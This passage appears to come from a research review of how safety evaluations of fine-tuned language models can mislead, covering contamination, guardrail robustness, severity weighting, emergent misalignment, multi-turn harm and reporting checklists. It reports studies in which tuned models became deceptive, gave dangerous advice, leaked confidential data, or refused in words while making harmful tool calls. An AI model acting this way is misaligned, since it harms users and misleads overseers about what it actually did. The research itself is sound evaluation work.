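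Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that safety training can help with unfamiliar requests. They trained one copy of a small model on safety text at the end of pre-training and another on ordinary web text, then gave both the same later training. The last stage, general preference training, reduced refusals in both. On the unsafe half of XSTest, refusals fell by 51.9 points in the web-text copy and 35.7 in the safety-text copy. Only 3 of those 200 prompts overlapped with the safety text, so overlap could explain at most 1.5 points of the 16-point difference. On BeaverTails, where the overlap was large, the safety-text copy's advantage was only 5 points after the researchers removed the overlapping prompts.

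A test is more informative when its prompts come from a different source than the training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, trains on WildGuard prompts and uses HarmBench only for evaluation. It also tests on 500 WildGuard prompts held out of training. The WildGuard result shows how well the training worked on similar requests, and the HarmBench result gives some idea of how well it works on less similar ones.

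### A fall of 57 points

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are classifiers that screen requests or responses. Safety researchers use some of them, such as Llama Guard 3, as judges. The test used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. This drop of 57.2 points was the largest among the ten models, and the smallest was 6.5 points.

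Part of the problem is that the two sets have different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. The public set has 500 harmless conversations, or 38% of the total, while the new set has 10, or 7%. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will do much better on the public set even if it has never seen any of the prompts. From Young's figures, we can work out a range for the results on harmful prompts alone, depending on how the model did on the ten harmless new prompts.

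| Model | All prompts: public | All prompts: new | Harmful only: public | Harmful only: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard's apparent 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the mixture. It missed most harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard did get worse on harmful prompts, dropping by 53 to 62 points.

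The new prompts were also much harder. Young hid their harmful purpose behind a business or research setting, whereas the plain JailbreakBench requests state it openly. One example in the paper asks what protects a company against social engineering, which many people would consider a fair question. Difficulty also made a large difference within the public set. Averaged over the models, the guardrails missed 8% to 24% of the plain JailbreakBench requests, depending on the category, but about 45% of public jailbreaks, some of which had been online since 2022. They missed 74% of the new prompts with a research setting and 87% of those with a business setting.

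Harder prompts could therefore explain most or all of Qwen3Guard's drop. Young suggests that training on public benchmarks may be responsible but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. Separating the two explanations would require new prompts about as hard as the old ones. The refreshed prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live* come closer to this, and they lowered scores by far less. Even with equally hard prompts, some responses would change because models are sensitive to wording.

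### Can anyone tell afterwards?

If the training data isn't public, researchers can't check it for overlap with the test and have to look for traces of the test in the model itself. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They trained models on half of the questions from six reasoning benchmarks, then checked whether ten detection methods could tell those questions from the other half. Many of these methods look for unusual confidence, on the theory that a model assigns higher probabilities to text it has seen before.

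The contamination raised a Qwen model's average score by 8.8 points. The best detector ranked a seen question above an unseen one 89% of the time, and several simpler ones did so about 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A short round of reinforcement learning on clean questions then weakened the detectors, but much of the unfair advantage remained. The contaminated model scored 45.6% after this round, compared with 40.5% for a model that had never seen the test questions. When the researchers contaminated a model that already reasoned well, as the last step of its training, nearly all the detectors did little better than guessing. The model had become more confident about similar unseen questions as well.

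These were reasoning tests, and refusals may be even harder to check. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests began with the same four words. A model that refuses this predictably will assign high probability to its refusals whether or not it was trained on the requests, so that probability is little help in detecting contamination.

For many released models, it is therefore unknown whether the training data included AdvBench. Angulo and colleagues allow "unknown" as an entry in their proposed disclosure form. They found that none of 41 evaluation documents addressed all five kinds of contamination, although their two coders often disagreed about how to classify what the documents reported.

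An ordinary method paper that tunes a model on school arithmetic is unlikely to add any harmful prompts, so the main uncertainty is what the starting model was trained on. The tuned model inherits the same history, but a leak cancels out when the two are compared only if tuning weakens refusals of familiar and unfamiliar prompts equally. If refusals trained on AdvBench prompts last longer than others, AdvBench will understate the damage. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, preference training lowered the web-text model's score by 51.9 points on XSTest but only 11.7 on AdvBench. AdvBench requests are blunter, which may fully explain the difference, but a method paper that tested only on AdvBench would have reported less than a quarter of the loss on XSTest.

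## Which harms does a refusal score leave out or average away?

Suppose two fine-tuned models each answer 20 of 400 harmful requests. One writes 20 insulting jokes, and the other writes 20 sets of working instructions for violent crimes. Both models have an attack success rate (ASR) of 5%, because the average doesn't reflect how severe each harm is.

A refusal score also covers only the situation tested, usually a single harmful request in a chat. It doesn't measure lies in response to innocent questions, advice that becomes dangerous over several messages, or harmful actions a model takes through software tools. Reporting results by category would help with the averaging but wouldn't capture these harms.

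### Counting every failure the same

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with a source such as earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

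A severity scale can still hide severe responses if researchers average the scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, four responses moving from 1 to 2 raise the average as much as one response moving from 1 to 5. That is only right if the worst response is four times as bad as a mild one, which few benchmarks try to establish. Category scores like those in *AIR-BENCH Live* preserve more information, but readers still have to decide which categories matter most.

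### Weighting failures by how common they are

Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each category by how often people make that kind of request:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

The result estimates how often a random query is a harmful request that the model answers. The paper illustrates this with Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on AIR-BENCH 2024 and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot interactions. The last column below gives each product, recalculated from the two inputs.

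| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The last two printed results don't follow from their inputs. The paper's appendix gives the two refusal rates the other way round, 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence. With those rates, the formula gives 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence, so the main table probably has the labels swapped. With either set of rates, the model answers requests for sexual content several times as often as requests about violence, but the printed table shows the reverse.

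When harms are weighted by prevalence, a serious loss of safety may barely change the score. If the model stopped refusing self-harm requests altogether, the sum of the four recalculated frequencies would rise by only 0.0005, from 0.0106 to 0.0111. A fall of 0.8 percentage points in the refusal rate for sexual content would raise it by the same amount. The weights also come from ordinary users, but someone planning an attack will ask about it even if few other people do.

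Yu and colleagues recognise this and add a third factor, severity. As an example, they estimate the yearly copyright liability of a medium-sized chatbot service:

$$0.6\% \times 1\% \times 0.2\% \times 3.65\text{ million} \times \$31{,}591 \approx \$14{,}000$$

The factors are the model's failure rate on copyright jailbreaks, the share of queries that are jailbreaks, the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, the number of queries per year, and a typical damages award. The paper rounds the result to $10,000 and presents it only as a rough illustration.

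Even here, rare and severe cases are easy to underestimate. The $31,591 figure is the average award on a logarithmic scale, but calculating an expected loss requires the ordinary average. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread the paper reports, the ordinary average is about 13 times as high, because a few very large awards account for most of the money. Help with a biological weapon has no record comparable to copyright's court awards, so a researcher would have to choose its severity weight, and that weight would dominate the result.

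Prevalence also depends on who uses the model. In another example by Yu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of conversations about teenage suicide attempts. But the estimated burden of harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because the researchers assumed a 59% platform share for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. The model in a method paper usually has no users to count, so reporting each category separately is safer than weighting the categories for an unknown service.

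### Do safety benchmarks measure one thing?

Averaging several benchmarks makes more sense if they all measure the same underlying property. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this with a method from educational testing. Item response theory treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as a question. The probability that model m gives the desired response to prompt j is

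$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of passing. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73% for a prompt with a = 1 and 95% for one with a = 3.

The researchers collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores, to find out how few underlying traits could reproduce the correlations between the eight abilities. One trait explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

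- **Refusal strictness.** Models that did well on HarmBench also did well on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89) and on AHB, a test of requests in unusual styles. They did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests.
- **Truthfulness.** This trait links TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. Its correlation with refusal strictness was only 0.01.
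- **Contextual harm.** AdvBench and a health benchmark called Health-ORSC had a moderate correlation of 0.58. This trait had a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The third trait is the least certain. A standard test for the number of factors supported three in one version and two in another, and the researchers say they can't cleanly decide between them. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by string matching, so shared scoring errors could explain part of their correlation.

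The evidence against a single trait is much stronger, and it matters for any combined score. An unweighted average of the eight benchmarks includes three measures of refusal strictness but only one of over-refusal. If fine-tuning raised a model's scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB by 6 points each and lowered its OR-Bench-Hard score by 12, the average would rise by 0.75 points, even though the model might only have become quicker to refuse.

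Truthfulness could also fall without any change in refusal strictness. But these correlations come from comparing different models, and fine-tuning a single model may change several traits at once.

HarmBench alone seems to measure more than one thing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed results from 81 language models on 398 of its prompts. They fitted item-response models to most of the results and used them to predict the rest. The best single-trait model gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 72%, compared with 77% for a model with separate traits for direct requests, requests with added context, and requests for copyrighted text.

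Copyright was the most distinct of the three. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends partly on whether it memorised the text, which has little to do with whether it will help with a crime. Fine-tuning that made a model forget song lyrics could therefore improve its HarmBench score. But two traits still predicted better than one after the researchers removed the copyright prompts, so copyright doesn't fully explain the result.

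### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Separate scores still cover only the harms that somebody tests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. This effect, called emergent misalignment, differs from a loss of refusals because it can appear even when the user asks something innocent.

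Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked refusals alongside other behaviour. They used LoRA to tune eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, such as insecure code and incorrect financial advice. They then tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 prompts, leaving out prompts on the same subject as the training data. For each kind, they measured how much of the possible increase had occurred:

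$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

where r is the share of responses that show the behaviour. If r rises from 60% to 80%, for instance, Δ is 0.5.

Averaged over the 13 datasets, Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate rose by 0.9 points, and its capability and coherence scores each changed by less than a point. Its Δ was 0.03 for dangerous content but 0.43 for deception. The models' deception rates before tuning ranged from 46% to 70%, so the deception Δ corresponds to an increase of roughly 13 to 23 points. A method paper that measured only refusals would probably have reported no change in safety.

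The refusal rate in this comparison covers all the prompts, including many that a model has no reason to refuse, so it isn't the same as an AdvBench score. Each combination of model and dataset used only one training seed. The size of the effect also varied widely between models. Six of the other seven changed more overall than Gemma-4-31B, while Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed.

Emergent misalignment can also occur in a model that never learned to refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every query. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers made this version about as misaligned as it made the safety-trained one. Refusing harmful requests and behaving well on ordinary ones therefore seem to be at least partly separate.

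Adding a few questions about misalignment to a refusal test may still miss misalignment caused by fine-tuning. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When a system prompt asked for answers to the same questions inside a Python template, a format that resembled the training data, the rate was 22% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25% for the one trained on 90%.

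A single misalignment rate also averages away differences in how models misbehave. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on eight standard questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' Δ differed by more than 0.20 for at least one kind of misbehaviour.

### Harm that builds over a conversation

Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 (68%) use single-turn exchanges. A model can decline a request and then give much the same help when the user asks a follow-up question.

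*TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested this with 500 medical conversations. In each, a user describes a serious illness, says they intend to treat it themselves and asks for guidance on medication. Two follow-up messages pursue the same plan in other ways, for example by asking what doctors usually prescribe. The researchers wrote all the messages in advance and didn't adapt them to the model's answers.

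Across eight models, 26.4% of first responses were unsafe, compared with 63.0% of second and 53.1% of third responses. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe response, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 96.2%.

The second response alone was unsafe more than twice as often as the first, a difference that the extra chances to fail in a longer conversation can't explain. These rates depend on the definition of harm, though. Naming a common antibiotic counted as unsafe if it helped the user's plan, even though the same fact would be harmless in a textbook. GPT-4o judged the responses by this definition, and its labels matched physicians' labels 94% of the time.

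The models in that study had no extra fine-tuning. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two medical models with the general models they came from, using three-turn conversations in Japanese that lead up to an unethical request. On a scale where 10 is safest, the score fell from 5.60 for Qwen3-8B to 4.50 for its medical version, and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter pair. These scores average all three turns, including opening messages that are mostly harmless, so they may understate the change on the final request. The study doesn't show whether a single-turn refusal test would have caught the decline.

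Single-turn tests still somewhat predict how models do in conversations. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.73 between models' single-turn and multi-turn scores. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite ranked third on single turns and eighth on conversations, so a single-turn score can't replace a multi-turn one.

### Refusing in words but not in actions

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. Agents can cause harm without writing a harmful sentence, and they sometimes refuse a request in writing but carry it out anyway. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal in the same turn. A judge that read only the text would have counted those responses as safe.

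*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests, first in an ordinary chat and then in a version with tools. Fixed rules classed a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected medical data without authorisation. In chat, Llama-3.1-70B refused 76% of requests and Qwen3-14B refused 75%. But with tools, Llama made unsafe calls on 29% of requests and Qwen on 54%. The wording also changed between the versions, so the tools may not account for the whole difference between the chat and tool results.

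Fine-tuning can increase harmful actions even when refusals rise. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on harmless web-browsing tasks and then gave it harmful ones.

| Response to harmful web tasks | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| Completed | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Neither refused nor completed | 82.5% | 30.2% |

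The last row, calculated from the other two, shows how both rates could rise. Before tuning, the model usually tried or went along with the harmful task but didn't finish it. Tuning made it a more competent agent and a slightly more cautious one. The percentages fit a test of 63 tasks, so refusals rose only from 2 to 8, while completed tasks rose from 9 to 36.

GPT-4o-mini showed a similar pattern after tuning on code tasks. Its refusal rate hardly changed, from 40% to 37%, while the share of harmful tasks it completed rose from 30% to 42%. Its success on harmless tasks rose from 41% to 70%, so greater skill probably explains some of the increase in harm. That increase matters to anyone deciding whether to release the agent, whatever the cause, but testing whether tuning damaged the safety training requires separating the effect of greater skill from any weakening of that training. In other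 models, including Llama-3.1-8B, refusals fell sharply, and a refusal rate on agent tasks would have given a clear warning.

General safety benchmarks can miss these changes too. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) used LoRA to tune Llama 3.3 70B on several sets of tool-use examples. In a simulated scenario, the model leaked confidential information in 4.6% of runs before tuning. The rate was 7.3% after tuning on ToolACE, a public dataset, 15.5% after tuning on harmless examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 24.9% after tuning on examples with harmful actions. Yet all the tuned models got worse by broadly similar amounts on four general benchmarks, which covered subjects such as toxicity and truthfulness. Dixit did not measure refusals, and the leaking rates come from very few prompts, so they may not hold in other scenarios.

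### Which omissions matter for which papers?

A reasonable reply is that no method paper can test everything. Domingues and colleagues trained 104 models and still lacked the resources for a second seed. There is also no agreed short list of tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) synthesised 373 studies and found no single multidimensional safety protocol that developers of leading models consistently use.

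Shorter tests make cost less of an obstacle. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues selected 25 prompts for each of three traits and estimated the full scores with a typical error of 4 to 7 points. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse in the score after fine-tuning, but not a three-point change. They also chose the prompts based on differences between released models, so other prompts may be better at detecting damage from fine-tuning. And a shortened refusal benchmark still can't measure harmful actions or behaviour over several turns.

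Which omissions matter depends mainly on what the fine-tuning teaches. If the training data is school arithmetic with correct answers, emergent misalignment is a fairly low priority, and weaker refusals are the better-documented risk. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the prompts from 12 of their 13 datasets with good answers, and found almost no misalignment. They used a low learning rate and only one pass through the data, so a higher rate or more passes might cause more misalignment.

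Emergent misalignment matters more when nobody has checked the training answers, as with code collected from the internet or advice written by another model. Correcting mistakes in the data may then be as useful as adding another safety benchmark. Models tuned for tone or personality also need tests for flattery and deception, because they can become less honest without answering harmful requests more often.

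For medical, legal or financial advice, the most important thing a refusal score leaves out is probably how the model responds to follow-up questions. People with a serious problem rarely stop after one message, and the comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that medical tuning can make a model less safe in conversation. A paper that only improves the accuracy of one-word diagnoses has less reason to test follow-up questions, unless it recommends the model for talking to patients.

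A paper about agents has the weakest case for reporting only chat refusals. Its method is meant to make a model better at completing tasks, which can include harmful ones. Its experiments already use an environment with tools where success can be measured, so adding some harmful tasks would take less work than it would for a paper on arithmetic.

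## What did earlier reporting reforms in machine learning achieve?

Earlier results in machine learning also depended on choices that readers couldn't see. Since 2019, the field's main conferences have tried to make authors report more through code policies, checklists and compulsory statements about social impact, and several researchers have measured how authors responded. None of these reforms was about safety scores, so they only show how authors react to reporting rules in general.

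### Ten runs of the same experiment

The reforms grew out of a problem in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with a well-known algorithm, TRPO, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which would normally convince readers that the two groups used different algorithms.

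The paper shows only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so a gap that large may not be typical. But comparisons this small were normal at the time. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), neither Henderson's group nor any of the papers it reviewed had used more than five seeds. Some authors had also reported an average of only their best trials.

The choice of code also affected scores. Henderson and colleagues ran three existing implementations of TRPO on the same robot, with the same network and amount of training. The average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205.

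*Machine Learning Reproducibility*, a conference talk by Pineau and Sinha (2019), reports a survey of 50 reinforcement learning papers published in 2018. Of these papers, 90% gave all the settings for their own algorithm, but only 60% gave them for the algorithms they compared it with. Only 55% linked to code, 20% explained how the settings were chosen, and 5% used a significance test. These figures must be rounded, because 5% of 50 papers is 2.5. The gap between 90% and 60% is particularly worrying, since a new method can look good simply because less effort went into tuning the old one.

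### The NeurIPS 2019 programme

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility programme with three parts, which Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. Authors had to complete a checklist about their methods and results at submission and again for the final version. The organisers also invited outsiders, often students doing a course project, to try to reproduce accepted papers. Finally, under a new policy, the conference expected authors to submit code for new algorithms but did not require it. The table compares that policy with two earlier ones, including one from ICML, another large machine learning conference.

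| Conference | Policy on code | Submissions with code | Final papers with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may include it | Not given | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Strongly encouraged, and counts in the decision | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected for accepted papers with new algorithms, but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

Code sharing rose from under 50% to about 75% in one year, a large increase, especially for a voluntary policy. But the data can't show how much of the rise the policy caused, because there is no NeurIPS 2019 without the policy to compare with. Code was much more common in final versions, when the policy asked for it, than at submission, which is consistent with the policy having an effect. However, many researchers prefer to release code only after their paper is accepted, so the same pattern could occur without any policy. Sharing code was also becoming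 more common elsewhere, as ICML's 67% suggests.

A link also doesn't prove that the code works, or even that it exists. At submission, at least one reviewer confirmed that the code was there for only 71.5% of the papers whose authors said they had provided it, though some reviewers may have missed it. Reviewers noted that code was available in 5,298 reviews. They looked at it in 2,255 of those (43%) and found it useful in 1,315 (25%).

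Reviewers were less enthusiastic about the checklist, and only 34% said the answers were useful for evaluating the submission. These reviewers also gave higher scores, but this may only mean that careful authors write better papers and fill in the checklist more carefully.

Asked whether they had clearly defined error bars, authors answered yes for 49% of submissions, no for 15% and "not applicable" for 36%, although only about 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. For 89% of submissions, authors also said that they had described how they ran their experiments, so at least a quarter of all submissions must have contained experiments for which the authors considered error bars not applicable.

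The 49% and the earlier survey's 5% aren't comparable, so they don't show that statistical practice improved tenfold. The survey covered only reinforcement learning, measured the use of significance tests instead of error bars, and didn't rely on authors' own answers.

Outsiders signed up to reproduce 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted, and NeurIPS reviewers assessed 84 of the resulting reports. Pineau and colleagues did not calculate an overall success rate from the reports, because most were too detailed to reduce to a score. They write that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers' quality.

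### Reporting more and doing more

The closest thing to a before-and-after study comes from natural language processing (NLP), the part of the field that works with text. Its main conferences introduced a similar checklist in 2020. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed checklists from four conferences. They compared the answers for accepted papers with the results of hand checks on 50 papers from 2018, which Smith, Dodge and colleagues had done for an earlier study. Eight of the ten items compared became more common, including details of settings and summary statistics such as averages and error bars.

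However, the later figures are the authors' own claims. In a hypothetical case, 57% of papers gave some detail before the checklist, and 80% of authors said they gave it afterwards. If only 71.5% of those claims were true, the rate at which NeurIPS reviewers confirmed code, the real share would still be 57%. Magnusson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures probably overestimate the improvement. They also found little further change over the next year.

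Medicine has used reporting checklists for longer than machine learning has. The best known, CONSORT, lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain. Pineau and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Turner and colleagues, which found that CONSORT made reporting more complete for 22 items. According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026), many medical journals now require such checklists, and one called TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models. But a more complete report doesn't mean a better trial, because researchers can clearly describe a poor way of assigning patients to treatments.

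Pineau and colleagues also mention the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which has reduced deaths and complications. Surgical teams use that checklist in the operating room, while they can still act on it, but authors can leave a reporting checklist until their experiments are over, when they can change little except the text.

Authors can release code or list settings without running anything new, but an error bar that covers the training seed requires several training runs. A rule about such error bars could therefore change the experiment. Neither Pineau's group nor Magnusson's counted how many seeds authors used before and after the checklists, so their data show at best that disclosure increased, not that experiments improved.

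In April 2020, Papers with Code, a website that matches papers with their code, tried to improve what authors disclosed by launching a checklist for how complete released code should be. NeurIPS made it part of that year's code submission process. Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) announced the launch, so it reports no results. NeurIPS still refers authors to guidance from Papers with Code and asks for training code, evaluation code and a list of the software needed to run them. The checklist is a sensible addition to the 2019 policy because an author could otherwise comply by linking to a nearly empty folder.

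### A compulsory paragraph about harm

In 2020, NeurIPS also began to require every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The statement didn't count towards the page limit. Authors got little official guidance on how to write it, as *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) points out.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in that year's proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, from a shortest of "Not applicable" to a longest of 4,337 words in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, which the organisers allowed if authors saw no application for their work. The opt-out rate was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

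Authors seemed more willing to discuss benefits than harms. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". This measure is crude, since "we foresee no negative consequences" adds to the negative count.

The NeurIPS broader impact requirement clearly made authors write something about impact, but there is much less evidence that it changed their research. The best evidence comes from an ethics review that NeurIPS introduced at the same time. Reviewers could flag a paper, and if its technical reviews were strong, the organisers sent it to ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that 13 papers went to the advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on the condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets.

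Removing a dataset is a real change to the research, but 13 papers is a tiny share of the more than 9,400 submitted that year. People who read the papers and could impose conditions also prompted the changes, so the changes don't show that writing a paragraph about harm made authors act differently.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explain that authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in where to discuss impacts on society. The new checklist covered both reproducibility and ethics, and included a question about whether the paper discussed potential negative impacts. Authors could put this discussion anywhere, but it now counted towards the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine. A paragraph about harm therefore took up space that authors could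 have used for another experiment. The data from Ashurst and colleagues stop at 2020, so they don't show whether authors wrote more or less about harm after the change.

### What the conferences ask for now

The 2026 NeurIPS checklist has 16 items. The conference rejects papers without a checklist before review, but it generally doesn't reject a paper for a "no" or "n/a" answer. The checklist includes a question about what any error bars cover, but its instructions also suggest "too computationally expensive" as an acceptable reason for leaving them out. Researchers who did only one training run for a method paper could give that reason.

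Two other items come close to covering safety. One is about whether a released model with a high risk of misuse has safeguards, such as usage guidelines or restrictions on access. The other is about negative impacts on society, but a paper on a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks doesn't have to discuss how it might help people make deepfakes. Researchers who develop a new variant of LoRA could reasonably decide that this exemption covers their paper.

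No item covers whether or how authors tested their model's safety. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its handbook to consider whether anyone could use their technology to harm people, including through misuse, but they can do this without measuring anything.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs several of the main NLP conferences, has its own checklist. ACL Rolling Review, its shared peer-review system, asks authors whether they report error bars or similar statistics, and whether readers can tell if a result is an average, a maximum or a single run. It also asks whether they discuss potential risks, including malicious use. Like the NeurIPS checklist, the ACL checklist has no question about safety testing.

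ICML (2024) asked about error bars more specifically, giving variation between random seeds over repeated experiments as its example. Researchers who trained their method once can meet the ACL's request for transparency by saying so, but they can't report the seed-to-seed variation in ICML's example without training again.

### Have checklists become box-ticking?

The conferences used to keep most completed checklists private. In 2025, ACL Rolling Review announced that EMNLP, a large NLP conference, would publish the checklist with each accepted paper (*EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*). For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026), Jinnath and Zhao analysed 73,922 answers from the published checklists of 3,214 papers.

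Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. That description is too harsh, because the ACL only asks whether the paper discusses risks. They also seem to count only 223 "no" answers among the 1,809 main-track papers, or about 12%. If so, most of the 53% answered "not applicable". Some of them may have been right, since the ACL's instructions say that many papers will be foundational research with no particular application.

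Authors who answer "no" to a question are supposed to explain why. Jinnath and Zhao rated 44.9% of 2,074 explanations as inadequate because they were missing or had ten words or fewer. Only 213, about 10%, were missing. A short explanation can be adequate, such as "We trained each model once because of cost", which has eight words, so the real share of poor explanations is probably well below 44.9%.

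In 281 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors contradicted themselves by answering "no" to a general question, such as whether they had used or created any data, code or models, and then "yes" to a question that only makes sense if they had. (The paper's abstract gives 6%, but its detailed counts support 15.5%.) Some authors also cited their limitations section as a discussion of risks when it covered only technical problems.

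In the blog post *standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) blames the forms themselves. He complains that the NeurIPS checklist has doubled in length to 3,800 words and now has three times as many items. One example he gives is the question of whether the claims in the abstract match the paper, which nobody is likely to answer "no".

The earlier NLP data also show signs of box-ticking. Papers with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item did worse than that trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some researchers ticked "yes" for everything without checking. If so, it is mildly reassuring that reviewers judged the papers themselves.

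Still, at two NLP conferences in 2021, 60% of reviewers called the checklist somewhat useful and 17% called it very useful. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that its main long-term value may be teaching new researchers what a paper should contain, a benefit that counting careless answers wouldn't measure.

### Which rules get useful answers?

Recht's complaint suggests that shorter lists would work better, plausibly because every extra question takes time and encourages people to skim, but none of these studies compared a short list with a long one. The kind of question may matter as much as the number. In the EMNLP data, authors explained their "no" answers better for questions about computational experiments than for questions about other subjects on the same form.

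Questions about experiments are easier to answer well because authors already have the details, and many are also easier to check. A reviewer can open a link to code in a few seconds, and see whether a table gives the number of training runs. Whether a paper has adequately discussed its risks is a matter of opinion, and a reviewer may have to read several sections to decide.

"Not applicable" needs a narrow definition. Under the general NeurIPS instructions, it can mean that a question doesn't apply or that the information isn't available. For a safety question, the first might mean that the paper involves no language model, and the second that the authors never tested their model. The current item on error bars is stricter and allows "not applicable" only for papers without experiments. Under that rule, at least a quarter of the 2019 submissions would have needed a different answer.

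A written reason is more useful than a bare "not applicable" because readers can dispute it. *Rollout Cards* (2026), which proposes a reporting standard for research on AI agents, includes a completed NeurIPS checklist. The reason given there for omitting error bars is that the main analysis only regrades existing results by a fixed procedure, so there is no randomness to measure. A critic could reply that the tasks are still a sample and that other tasks might give different results.

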